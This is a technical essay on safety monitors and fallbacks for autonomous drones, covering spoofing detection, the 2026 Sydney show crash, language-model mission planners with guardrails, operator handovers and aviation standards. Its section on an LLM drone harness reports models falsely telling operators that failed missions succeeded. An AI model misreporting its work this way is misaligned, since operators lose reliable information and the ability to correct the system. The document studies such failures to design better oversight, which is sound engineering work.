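Park and Yoo evaluated the test only in simulations, with 16 drones in a formation 90 m wide. It detected the attack in 13–60% of 10-second windows in straight flight, and in every window when the formation turned and the receivers measured frequency shifts precisely. An earlier countermeasure detected it in at most 5%. At the 13% rate, the chance of detection within a minute would be 57% if successive windows were independent, but it is probably lower because they share nearly the same satellite geometry. A lone delivery drone cannot use the method, and halving a group's width lets a transmitter escape detection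 from a quarter of the distance.

After detecting a problem, a group of drones needs a way to decide what to do. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a proposal from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, divides that decision among three levels. At the first, each drone has its own monitors and can switch to a backup flight controller. At the second, a better-equipped drone combines reports from its neighbours, or the drones reach a decision together. A ground station oversees the mission and can overrule the other two levels.

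TII's proposal grades problems from A to D. A minor calibration fault is an A, a brief loss of communication with one drone is a B, and satellite jamming of part of the group is a C. A cyber-attack on the control system of the whole group is a D, and a drone that detects one reports it directly to the ground station. The report needs a working radio link, which an attacker may have jammed, so each drone must be able to reach a safe state without an answer. Agreement among the drones does not prove that their positions are correct, since all of them may have accepted the same false shift. TII gives no measurements of how well the scheme handles these cases.

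### Altered software

Engineers can protect the drone's programs with a *digital signature*. The manufacturer calculates it from the program with a secret key, and the drone checks it with a matching public key before running the program. If even one instruction has been changed, the check fails and the drone should not take off.

A signature shows who approved the software, but signed software can still contain a bug that an attacker can exploit in flight. An old version with a known bug also still has a valid signature, so the drone must separately reject outdated versions. The signature should cover maps and settings as well as code, because a check of the code alone would not detect that a geofence had been moved 2 km outward.

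If the primary controller is running altered software, its reports about itself have little value. A monitor with its own sensors can still measure height, tilt and distance from obstacles, and compare them with limits that the primary controller cannot change. This protection is more credible if the monitor runs on separate hardware. To act on the dangers it detects, the monitor must also have a path to the motors that the altered software cannot block.

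The fail-safe logic also needs protection. *Glitch in the Sky* (Hsiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that induced hardware faults can suppress or alter its responses, so correct code is not enough. Operators also have to control access to the hardware, and an independent component should check that an ordered takeover has happened. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) project *IntelPlaMo*, which runs until 2028, is based on the premise that no existing mechanism can guarantee secure autonomous flight during cyber-attacks or system failures.

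### Takeovers that an attacker provokes

Waiting for several alarms in a row before handing over control gives little protection against a deliberate false signal, which can last as long as the attacker keeps transmitting. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces the number of takeovers an attacker can trigger, but it also makes a real danger easier to hide.

How the monitor combines its sensors determines how many an attacker must falsify. If any one sensor can trigger a takeover, falsifying one is enough to provoke it, and if all must agree, falsifying one is enough to prevent it. If two out of three sensors of different kinds must agree, one false reading can neither provoke nor prevent a takeover. Two false readings still can, so the sensors should have as little in common as possible.

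As with an alarm from a learned monitor, a disagreement about position should trigger only mild actions, such as slowing down and ignoring satellite data. Opening the parachute should require evidence from sensors that satellite signals cannot affect. For each point on the route, engineers should check what would happen if the fallback started there for no reason. If the drone would land on a busy road, they should change the route or the fallback.

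An attacker can endanger a drone by repeatedly triggering takeovers, even if each one is harmless. Ten 30-second pauses use 30% of the ridge drone's charge. After two or three pauses, it should go to a landing site it can reach without satellites. It should trust satellite positions again only after they have agreed with its independent estimate for some time, not as soon as they look normal.

### The Sydney drone show

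The failure over Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026 shows that a fallback can work as designed and still bring drones down near people. About 1,000 drones took off for the evening show at the Vivid festival, and 89 crashed without hurting anyone. *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (Cove, 2026) reports that 83 fell into the water and six landed on boardwalks and a bridge.

The operator, Skymagic, blamed an unforeseen change in the radio environment after take-off. According to the company's statement, quoted in Nelson's *Earth-Bound* (2026), the change made some drones' positions less accurate, and these drones started fail-safe landings. Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video* quotes the company as saying that the crew stopped the fleet in the air, assessed the problem, and then sent the unaffected drones home. If this account is right, the crew chose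 well, because the pause gave people time to find out which drones could make the return flight, and those without an accurate position did not attempt it.

Skymagic says that no drone left the safety boundary. A witness said that drones fell within metres of people he was with and seemed to be well outside their flying zone. *Man of Many's RIP to the 89 Vivid Drones That Plunged Into Sydney Harbour* describes the people nearby as workers on the marina wharf. It is unclear from the published accounts whether those workers were inside the boundary.

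No official finding on the cause of the accident had appeared by early October 2026. Skymagic reported no early signs of foul play, and the head of the state tourism agency said there had been no deliberate interference. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau classes the accident partly as a data-link event (ATSB, 2026) and expects to finish its investigation in the last quarter of 2026.

An earlier accident shows why it is better to wait for an independent cross-check before blaming interference. In July 2023, 427 of 500 show drones fell into the harbour at Melbourne. Many had drifted out of position and started fail-safe actions, as they might under interference. *ATSB's Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* found that the cause was wind of more than twice the drones' limit. Investigators ruled out spoofing after the flight by checking that the positions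 on the operator's screen matched footage from an independent security camera.

The Melbourne drones also needed a correction signal from a receiver on the ground to improve the accuracy of their satellite positions from several metres to centimetres. They flew as little as 1.5 m apart and had no sensors to avoid each other. Losing the correction could cause collisions in such a fleet even if the satellite signals were genuine. The investigation will need to establish whether anything similar happened in Sydney.

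### A forced descent over a crowd

The flight area for Sydney's drones was mostly over water, whereas a stadium may have 50,000 people in it. In their March 2022 white paper *Protecting AI systems, preventing misuse*, Beyerer and Müller-Quade imagine criminals using malware to turn drones against spectators at a World Cup football match.

In the well-protected version of the scenario, Plattform Lernende Systeme, the German expert network behind the paper, gives each drone rules that the malware cannot change. The drone must stay at least five metres from people and a minimum distance from the ground. If the malware falsifies the height reference and the drones sink, ultrasound or radar sensors detect that they are too low. The isolated rules then take control, slow the drones down and make them descend evenly, and nobody in the scenario is harmed. The rules are certified and ideally come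 from another manufacturer.

The detection is sound, since a false height reference does not change the distance an ultrasound sensor measures. The descent is more doubtful. A drone above a packed stand cannot land without coming within five metres of people, so in that case the rules contradict each other.

Obeying the five-metre rule until the battery ran out would be worse, because the hovering drone would then fall. A 725 g drone, like those in Melbourne, would hit with about 36 joules of energy after a five-metre fall, ignoring air resistance, compared with about 0.4 joules if it descended at 1 m/s. A slow descent is therefore much safer, but the propellers would still be spinning when the drone reached the spectators' heads and hands.

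Descending at the same speed helps the drones avoid each other, because they keep their spacing until the lowest ones land. By contrast, the ATSB warns that sending a whole fleet back to its launch site at once would probably cause many collisions. But wind can carry descending drones sideways. A drone that takes 20 seconds to descend from 20 m could drift up to 60 m in a 3 m/s wind if it has no way to hold its position. A football pitch is about 68 m wide, so even a drone above the centre could end up in the stands. A sensor that measures only the distance to the ground would not detect the drift.

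The distance sensors that detect the false height could instead keep the drone level for a while. If it also has a trusted downward camera, it could move sideways to an empty part of the pitch and then descend. Finding that place without a reliable position may require image recognition, which is harder to certify than a minimum distance. A simpler solution is to fly only over ground or water that organisers keep empty, with a margin wide enough for the worst expected drift. The isolated rules can then trigger a descent without a check for people underneath.

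## Supervising mission decisions, and the operator's role

A drone can avoid people, terrain and geofences for a whole flight and still carry out its mission badly. Suppose a rescue team borrows the ridge drone to look for a missing hiker. The drone could search the wrong valley until its battery runs low, skip a stream bed to finish a less promising hillside, or turn back ten minutes before it would have found her. These flights would all pass the height, battery and geofence checks, as would a landing in the wrong village.

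### Guardrails for a swarm that searches

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes checks on decisions of this kind. Its framework, CAIRN, uses a language model to interpret clues, because nobody can list in advance every object a lost person might leave behind. But the model's answers can be inconsistent. The team showed a model a picture of a damaged blue bicycle and explained that the missing cyclist had been riding a red one. The model called the bicycle relevant in one reply and ruled it out in another.

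CAIRN therefore keeps the choice of search strategy in a separate Bayesian model, which gives each of five strategies a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. When a clue supports a strategy, the software multiplies that strategy's probability by 1 + γ and rescales all five so that they add up to 1. With the weights in the paper's worked example,

γ = ½ · relevance + ¼ · confidence in identifying the object + ¼ · confidence in what it implies

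A "high" rating counts as 0.8, "medium" as 0.4 and "low" as 0.1. When a red hat in a lake matches a missing girl's hat, it is rated "high" on all three, so γ is 0.8. The table applies this to one of the paper's sets of starting probabilities.

| Search strategy | Before | After one such clue | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region around the last known position | 65% | 59% | 41% |
| Waterways | 12% | 20% | 44% |
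| Trails | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| Shelters | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Contours | 5% | 5% | 3% |

The first guardrail depends on how evenly probability is spread across the strategies. If one strategy is much more likely than the rest, a drone may act within it or switch to it, but needs the operator's approval to leave it. If several strategies are about equally likely, the drone may switch between them and only has to notify the operator. The swarm would therefore need the operator's approval to go to the lake because of one hat.

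Another guardrail weighs the resources an action would use against its likely benefit. A drone may make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree without asking, but it queues a detour that would use many more resources for people or the swarm's planner to review. CAIRN also has three "advocates", language-model agents that review plans for safety, ethics and regulation. If a plan crosses protected airspace to reach a capsized boat, the regulatory advocate might object while the ethical advocate supports the flight. If the advocates cannot agree, the operator decides.

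A fixed safety envelope applies to all these decisions. It sets limits on height, distance from home, permitted areas and battery reserve, and nothing the language model outputs can change it. It works like the rule-based monitors described earlier.

The other guardrails depend partly on language models, which limits their independence. The language model supplies the ratings for relevance and implications, which make up three quarters of γ. If it wrongly rates three old hats as highly relevant, the probabilities shift to the lake, and the first guardrail allows the drones to go there without approval. The advocates are also language models, so they may make the same mistakes as the planner.

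Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN in a simplified simulator with seven profiles of lost people, 20 clues and three locations. In one search, seven drones looked for a girl near a lake. The swarm ignored a pair of spectacles, inspected a piece of red cloth and asked the operator before moving to the water, where a drone found her. The team reports that the system behaved as expected, but gives no success rate or comparison with an ordinary grid search. The simulator left out take-off and collision avoidance, and the team chose many of the probabilities by judgement. They planned to test the system on real drones but had not yet done so.

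Each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds. Five stages in a row would take about two and a half to four minutes, and during that time the ridge drone could fly more than 2 km. A search can often wait that long for a new plan, but no part of this pipeline could react in time to avoid a hillside.

### Language-model planners with checks in flight

Newer designs put the checks between the language model and the autopilot. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) has a model write a complete plan at once, as a list of commands such as "take off to 5 m" and "move forward 3 m". Separate software checks each movement before it reaches the PX4 autopilot. If a height is outside the permitted band, the software changes it to the nearest allowed value. If a movement would cross the geofence, the software cancels the command and asks the model for a new plan. The number of new plans it can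 request is limited.

The team tested 108 instructions in simulation, eight of which asked for something unsafe, but reported patterns of behaviour without success rates. Plans with explicit distances were the most reliable. In missions with several steps, an undetected failure in one step could ruin the rest. The model handles moving objects poorly because it revises its plan only when a command fails. The checks cover only height and horizontal position, so a command that passes them could still fly the ridge drone into rising ground.

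*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that accepts commands from a language model, checks them against limits on height, speed and position, and passes the permitted ones to ArduPilot or PX4. These checks typically add 0.12 milliseconds of delay. In 110 simulated trials, eleven model configurations received an order to fly 50 km north, far beyond the geofence. The model declined in 48 trials. In the other 62 it tried to obey, and the server blocked the flight every time.

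This is good evidence that the block works, but all 110 trials used the same order, so they are weak evidence about less obvious violations. The team also wrote both the server and its tests. Results were worse for bad decisions inside the permitted area, which a geofence cannot detect. Of 1,037 scored trials, nearly all simulated, 123 failed, and in 62 of those the model reported success to the operator. In 30 of the 62, it was repeating a false success message from the server. In one trial, the drone should have been at the launch point, but the model reported that the mission was complete while giving a position 1,209 m away.

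A mission monitor should measure progress from the drone's position, not from the planner's progress reports. Storing the mission outside the language model's conversation also helps. In one simulation, the server held the plan and completed a 37.8-minute survey even though the controlling program, a script with no language model, was absent for four minutes. When language models supervised a shorter survey, only three of nine trials passed.

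The team also flew real quadcopters in netted cages, with a safety pilot ready to take over by radio. The models passed 25 of 27 scored trials, and during one flight the server rejected a target 30 m outside the fence. Ramos Silva and Burke present these flights as demonstrations, since 27 short trials in a cage are too few to estimate a failure rate.

### Checking the operator's commands too

A person can also give a command that leads to a crash. Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, treat speech, gestures and on-screen buttons as requests that the drone must check before it moves:

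1. The software interprets the request and estimates how confident it is in that interpretation.
2. It plans a short movement, for example at most 1 m sideways or 0.5 m up or down.
3. It checks the path against terrain, other drones, the drone's own limits and the quality of the available data.
4. If the path is unsafe, it shortens the movement until it is safe, or rejects the request if no safe version exists.
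5. It keeps checking during the movement, and stops the drone in a hover if a limit is about to fail.

The drone also turns to face its operator and interprets directions from her point of view. If she says "go right", the drone moves to its own left. This removes a common confusion, because a person on the ground often cannot see which way a distant drone is pointing.

Each movement must stay within a small sphere, with a radius of 5 m in the paper's example. But the sphere moves with the drone at each new command, so it does not limit the total distance covered by a series of commands. Twenty requests to "go down" could lower the drone by 10 m. Keeping the drone from hitting the ground therefore depends on the terrain check and its map.

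Nelson and colleagues built a laboratory prototype with a simple simulated drone that stopped or shortened its movements when obstacles appeared in its path. The prototype does not account for wind, satellite drift or radio delay, and the team tested gestures only at close range in ideal conditions.

Even a correctly recognised command can be ambiguous. "Fly at 20 m" could mean 20 m above the launch point, the ground or sea level. Ramos Silva and Burke report that mixing up these references in their own code had five times turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground.

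### When to hand control to a person

A person needs time to take over, and most measurements of that time come from cars. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. At full speed, the ridge drone would cover 41 m in 2.72 seconds and almost 300 m in 19.79 seconds. Handovers without warning are particularly dangerous. In one study cited in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), the automation switched off silently and 75% of drivers could not prevent the car from leaving its lane.

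Drone operators may need longer than drivers to take over, because they have to work out the situation from a screen. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that becomes unstable in strong wind at high altitude with a mountain in its camera view. An operator who sees only the picture might make the drone climb to avoid the mountain, when it needs to descend out of the wind. In the paper's online study, participants chose the right response more often when the take-over request combined a spoken reason with highlighted sensor readings. Shortening the message to fragments such as "Strong wind!" did not make them faster or more accurate.

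The study allowed 17 seconds for the whole handover: 10 for the request and up to 7 for the response. This was a design choice and not a measured reaction time, but it is a useful planning figure. A handover makes sense only if

time until the fallback must act > radio delay + wait for a free operator + time to understand and respond

If the ridge drone is flying at full speed towards a cliff 60 m away, it reaches its last safe braking point in 2.5 seconds. That is too soon for a 17-second handover to an operator, so the fallback has to act. If the drone is instead above the busy road with 13% charge, it can hover for 30 seconds before it must leave for the clearing, which is enough time for the handover if an operator is free.

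In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) worked with the delivery company Wing to test, in its simulator, how the number of drones a pilot supervises affects the pilot. Pilots supervised either 25–30 or 80–100 drones in flight while dealing with approaching aircraft and worsening weather. Their overall workload did not differ significantly between the two conditions and generally stayed in the normal range. Adams and colleagues conclude that this debunks the theory that supervising more drones makes pilots perform worse.

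That conclusion is too broad. Data for the larger fleet came from six pilots, and Wing was a partner in the study. The drones were highly automated, so the pilots mainly watched the airspace and decided whether to pause operations. The result supports having one person supervise many drones that rarely need help, but it does not show that one person can take over several at once.

Suppose each drone asks for help once every two hours, at random, and each request takes the operator one minute. With 27 drones, the average wait for the operator is about 9 seconds. With 90 drones, it is 90 seconds, which is far too long for the drone above the road. Waits would be longer in a storm, because many drones might ask at the same time.

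The operator must also have better information than the drone, or at least different information. If false satellite signals corrupt the drone's estimate of its position, the operator's map shows the same false position. People may also accept a drone's explanation too readily, a tendency called *automation bias*. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes a way to study this, in which people, some of whom get incorrect information from a drone, watch a recorded mission and describe what they think is happening.

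The table applies these considerations to the ridge drone.

| Situation | Immediate action | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff 60 m ahead at full speed | The fallback brakes | The operator, once the drone is hovering |
| Low battery above the road | The drone hovers for up to 30 seconds | The operator if an answer arrives in time, otherwise the fallback |
| Control link lost beyond the crest | The fallback flies to the village meadow | The fallback |
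| Satellite position in doubt | The drone holds position by camera | The operator only with an independent view of the drone |
| Two promising search areas, good link | The drone continues its current search | The operator |

In every case the drone has a safe action to carry out while it waits, so a slow answer or a lost link does not leave it without a controller. CAIRN needs the same kind of default when it sends the operator a request, because a request sent from behind a ridge may never arrive.

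What developers do in practice is hard to establish. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked how autonomous systems respond to errors and violations. The most common answers were notifying an operator (30%) and handing over control (20%). Only 3% said that the system took control away from the operator. Just 34 people answered this question, in 2019, and the wider survey covered many industries, of which space was the most common. Respondents could choose several answers, yet the figures add up to about 100%, so they may be shares of answers rather than of people. The results suggest that systems rarely overrode a person, but they are weak evidence about drones today.

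### May the fallback override a person?

The argument for letting a drone override its operator is that people make mistakes the drone can detect. Nelson and colleagues list poor visibility, distraction, loss of spatial awareness and recklessness as causes. The F-16's ground-avoidance system saved an unconscious pilot because it did not need his consent to act.

The argument against it is that the person may have information the drone lacks. Nelson and colleagues also want operators to be able to redirect a drone when its software cannot interpret the situation, for example during a medical delivery. A person can decide that saving a life justifies losing the drone, and someone has to be accountable for that decision. In the flights by Ramos Silva and Burke, the safety pilot could therefore stop the motors by radio without going through the server or the language model.

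Suppose the ridge drone is hovering 30 m above a slope in strong wind, and the operator orders it down to 10 m. A power cable crosses the slope 18 m above the ground, on the drone's map but outside the camera's view. The drone would hit the cable if it obeyed and stay in the wind if it refused to move. With a required clearance of 5 m, the method of Nelson and colleagues would let it descend to 23 m and stop there. The operator wanted to escape the wind without hitting a cable, so the override serves her purpose, especially if the drone also reports why it stopped.

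Now suppose that the power company removed the cable last month and a rescue helicopter is approaching at the drone's height. The operator can see that the way down is clear, but the drone's map still shows the cable. The drone will stay in the helicopter's path unless she can overrule it, for example by confirming that the cable is gone when the drone reports it as the obstacle.

If the cable is real but missing from the map, the drone will accept 24 half-metre descents and hit it on the last one. Neither the operator nor the fallback has the information to prevent this. Another sensor might detect the cable, but a rule about who has the final say would not help.

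A supervisory system also needs a rule for missing or unreliable data. The model by Nelson and colleagues blocks a requested movement when confidence in the terrain data is too low. The server by Ramos Silva and Burke still allows landing, returning and holding when it has no current data from the drone, but rejects commands that start new movements. Blocking a descent is safer if there is a hidden cable below, but if a motor is failing, it could be worse than landing on uncertain ground.

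The fallback should therefore override an unsafe order by default, but let the operator confirm the order if the only evidence of danger is a map that may be wrong. If a working sensor detects the obstacle, the case for blocking the descent is much stronger, though the operator should still be able to terminate the flight. A radio override that bypasses every check is most useful to a pilot who can see the drone. If the drone is on the far side of the ridge, the pilot might have only the camera picture that failed to show the cable.

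## Keeping the fallback independent, and what standards and regulators require

In SOTER's 34 simulated crashes, both controllers depended on the same ordinary operating system, whose delays disabled the fallback that should have saved the drone. Engineers call a fault that disables several parts at once a *common-cause failure*.

Even a few of these failures can outweigh everything else. Suppose the ridge drone's primary controller does something dangerous once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to save the drone in one case out of 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the drone crashes this way about once in a million hours. Now suppose that 1% of the dangerous failures have a cause that also disables the monitor:

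0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011 crashes per hour

That is about one crash every 91,000 hours, or 11 times as many. Making the monitor ten times more reliable would improve this only to one every 99,000 hours, while halving the shared causes would improve it to one every 167,000.

The table shows how this could happen on the ridge flight.

| What the monitor and the primary share | How one fault disables both |
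|---|---|
| Processor or operating system | A planner stuck in a loop uses all the computing time, so the monitor's checks come late or not at all |
| Power supply | Full thrust against a gust pulls the voltage down, and everything on board restarts |
| Sensors or state estimate | A height reading 30 m too high hides the crest from both the planner and the minimum-height check |
| Software library | A faulty conversion from feet to metres puts the same wrong crest height into the route and the terrain check |
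| Written requirements | Two teams both take "height" to mean height above the launch point, when it should be height above the ground |

The last two are the hardest to find, because every part works exactly as its programmers intended.

### Degrees of separation

Engineers can separate the monitor and fallback from the primary controller to different degrees. Each row below adds protection to the one above it.

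| Arrangement | Added protection against | Still shared |
|---|---|---|
| Separate programs on one computer | A crash of the primary's program | Operating system, processor, power, sensors |
| Reserved memory and computing time for each program | A program that overwrites memory or runs for too long | Processor, power, sensors |
| Separate computers | A failed processor or operating system | Often power, sensors and data cables |
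| Separate power, sensors and connection to the motors | A failed supply, a bad sensor or a blocked cable | Motors, airframe, requirements, often code |
| Code written by another team | Bugs in shared code | Motors, airframe, requirements |

Reserving computing time for the fallback would have dealt with the kind of delay that caused the SOTER crashes, without a second computer. A parachute with its own battery is more independent than any option in the table because it does not need the motors. In the stadium scenario, the isolated rules ideally come from another manufacturer, as in the last row of the table.

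Researchers at the University of Kansas put the fallback on a separate computer in *A Simplex Architecture for Intelligent and Safe Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2016). The primary controller ran on a fast multicore computer, an Nvidia Tegra TK1, and the fallback ran on a much simpler, low-cost Arduino. If a software bug or a brief hardware fault stopped the Tegra, the Arduino flew the drone until the Tegra recovered. The same bug is unlikely to crash two such different computers. The Arduino's simplicity matters as much as its separation, because a simpler computer is easier to check.

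A second computer helps only if its commands can reach the motors. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor on its own hardware with a dedicated cable to the flight computers, so that a fault that floods the ordinary data cables with messages would not block the monitor's commands. The extra equipment adds weight and uses power, so the design is intended for drones of more than 10 kg. A small delivery drone may have to make do with reserved computing time and a simple separate chip.

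Their monitor is less independent than its hardware suggests. The team criticises designs that rely on software to report its own faults, yet in the team's example the flight control software detects a motor problem and reports it to the monitor. The monitor does receive battery data directly. For satellite navigation, it checks a measure of how well the visible satellites are spread across the sky, but a false signal can imitate well-spread satellites and pass this check.

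### The parts that ASTM names

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) lists the parts of this arrangement and the requirements for it. It calls the primary controller a "complex function" and the fallback a "recovery function". The complex function can be any hardware or software that lacks the evidence usually required in aviation, including machine learning and bought-in components whose source code is unavailable. It can also be a person. In the standard's example of ground-collision avoidance, the pilot is the complex function, because a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness.

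| Part | Task | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Prepares sensor data for the other parts | Handle invalid or out-of-range values, check that readings are consistent with one another, and report their accuracy and delay |
| Safety monitor | Detects danger and selects who flies | Watch the aircraft, the commands or both continuously, select exactly one source of commands, and rank the fallbacks if there are several |
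| Switch | Passes on the selected commands | Take orders only from the monitor, and always pass on exactly one source |
| Recovery functions | Fly the aircraft after a takeover | Use only checked data, have a command ready when selected, and keep the aircraft within its limits |

The input manager checks data in two ways. A range check rejects impossible values, such as a compass reading of 400 degrees. A check against a model of the drone's motion catches readings that are in range but imply a movement the drone can't make, such as a heading that swings from north to south in a hundredth of a second.

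This design has its own shared cause of failure, because the monitor and the fallback both get their data from the input manager. A mistake there could hide the danger from the monitor and then mislead the fallback. The switch can also fail, and no takeover can happen if it sticks. ASTM therefore requires designers to build all four parts to the level of rigour set by a safety assessment, and to make sure the system detects and handles their failures. Designers can choose how to do that. The NASA design by Hook and Skoog, which builds on the standard's 2017 edition, adds a second switch for such cases.

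Designers must also account for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and prevent harmful jolts when control switches. The standard only recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms, preventing chattering and keeping the parts separate. It excludes the integration of hardware and software from its scope and lets designers divide the parts between hardware and software as they like. It therefore does not outright forbid running the monitor on the same processor as the primary controller. Whether that is acceptable depends on the safety assessment, for which ASTM refers designers to other standards.

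Another requirement limits where the drone may rely on the system. Designers have to work out its *coverage*, the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one fallback can keep the aircraft safe:

coverage = (all conditions covered by any fallback) ∩ (all conditions covered by any monitor)

The symbol ∩ means that a condition must belong to both sets. Suppose engineers have shown that the ridge drone's braking fallback works in winds up to 9 m/s and that its parachute works above 40 m. At a height of 30 m in a 12 m/s wind, neither fallback has been shown to work, so the drone is outside the coverage even if its monitor works perfectly. The drone must not rely on runtime assurance there, which is another reason to set a firm wind limit at the crest.

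The formula could also overstate coverage. Suppose the only monitor that works in fog detects a low battery, and the only fallback that works in fog avoids obstacles. Fog is then in both sets, so the formula counts it as covered, even though no monitor would detect an obstacle. Engineers should therefore match monitors and fallbacks for each hazard before combining the sets.

ASTM first issued the standard in 2017. The 2021 edition lets developers update the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval, which is useful for learned software because developers retrain it often. ASTM's catalogue lists the 2021 edition as active, but Giacomossi and colleagues refer to the 2017 edition, so a claim of compliance should include the year.

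### Dividing a safety target

A standard that asks for "the necessary level" of rigour leaves open how good a monitor has to be. Giacomossi and colleagues calculate this for a group of search-and-rescue drones. They divide each drone's equipment into three parts:

- A mission computer runs the unproven swarm software, which decides where to search.
- A pair of flight computers keeps the drone stable and navigates.
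- The separate monitor limits the drone's speed, lands it or sends it back to base when something fails.

Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from A, the strictest, to E, which requires no structured process. The team assigns level B to the monitor, C to the flight computers and D to the swarm software, so the monitor, which has the least freedom, needs the most evidence.

The target is less than one uncontrolled crash of a drone in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The team took this figure from civil aviation and approximates the crash rate as

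crash rate = flight computer failures × (1 − C) + monitor hardware failures

Here C is the *monitor coverage*, the share of flight computer failures that the monitor detects and contains. (This differs from ASTM's coverage, which is a set of conditions.) The paper assumes one flight computer failure in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ per hour) and one undetected monitor failure in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). The monitor's own failures use up a tenth of the target, which leaves 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the failures it misses:

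1 − C < (10⁻⁷ − 10⁻⁸) / 10⁻⁴ = 0.0009

The coverage must therefore be above 0.9991, so the monitor may miss at most nine failures in 10,000. The requirement changes with the quality of the flight computer:

| Hours between flight computer failures | Coverage needed | Failures the monitor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99991 | 9 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.9991 | 9 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.991 | 9 in 1,000 |
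| 1,000,000 | 0.91 | 9 in 100 |

If the monitor's hardware failed dangerously once in ten million hours, those failures alone would equal the failure rate the target allows, so no coverage would be high enough.

These figures are calculated, not measured, and the failure rates behind them are assumptions or design requirements. The team leaves the hardware, the formal verification of the monitor and the flight tests for future work. Showing a coverage of 0.9991 by experiment with 95% confidence would take about 3,300 randomly chosen faults without a miss.

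The calculation also leaves out bad decisions by the swarm software, which are likely to be far more common than the flight computer failures it covers. In the SOTER simulation, the fallback took over about once an hour. If each of those takeovers had prevented an uncontrolled crash, a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour would let the monitor miss only about one in 11 million such cases, a rate too low to confirm in flight. The target is realistic only if the primary controller is already fairly reliable, so ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor complex function.

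The paper's estimate for the loss of both flight computers, 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, also assumes that they fail independently. But both run the same navigation software, so a single bug could disable them both, as with the identical copies that Sha and colleagues criticised in 1995. If only 1% of failures affected both computers, the rate would be about 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the target.

The analysis of collisions between drones has a similar weakness. For a collision, the swarm's planning and the drone's last-moment avoidance must both fail. Both run on the same mission computer, which has no backup, so one crash would disable both. The monitor would then order a safe action such as a return to base, and each drone would fly home at its own assigned height. This reduces the danger, but a drone already on a collision course could hit its neighbour first.

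A second failure during the flight home also matters. The paper puts the chance of one at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a ten-minute return and describes this as below the target of 10⁻⁷, although it is 170 times larger. The first number is a chance per return flight and the target is a rate per hour, so comparing them requires multiplying the first by the number of returns per hour. With one return every 10,000 hours, the result is 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is below the target. With one return every 100 hours, it is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, so second failures alone exceed the target.

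The team also calculates how fast the monitor must react when a motor fails. With 60 N more thrust on one side, an arm 0.5 m long and a moment of inertia of 0.25 kg·m², a six-rotor drone starts to roll with an angular acceleration of 120 radians per second squared. The paper takes 30 degrees as the largest tilt from which the drone can recover. It reaches that angle after

√(2 × 0.524 / 120) ≈ 0.093 seconds

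The planned response takes 0.1 seconds, half to detect the fault and half to correct it. On these figures, the correction comes slightly too late. The team gives a range of 0.08 to 0.15 seconds for such drones and says engineers must check the value for each one.

### The proposed US rule for flights out of sight

Most commercial uses of drones depend on flights *beyond visual line of sight*, where nobody on the ground watches the drone directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (August 2025) proposed general rules, known as Part 108, for such flights at low altitude. AVweb reported that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and was due by 7 December 2026. The requirements may change before the final rule appears.

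Under the proposal described in the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, drones of up to 1,320 lb (599 kg) would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers would instead test them against industry standards that the FAA accepts, and set limits on their operation. A standard like ASTM's could then carry legal weight if the FAA accepts it for this purpose, but its recommendations on separation and false alarms would not be binding unless the FAA made them so.

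Under the proposed rule described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, operators would need approval for the area in which they fly. They would also have to launch from controlled sites with approved boundaries, stay within 400 ft (122 m) of the ground, and ensure radio coverage, with particular attention to lost links.

That ceiling could conflict with the rule for crossing the ridge, which has the drone climb to 50 m above the crest while it is still a kilometre away, to stay out of the sinking air. If the ground there is more than 72 m below the crest, the drone will exceed the height limit. The operator would have to choose a lower crossing, follow the slope more closely or ask for an exception. A fallback that climbs away from danger can also exceed the limit, so engineers need to know before the flight whether an emergency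 allows this.

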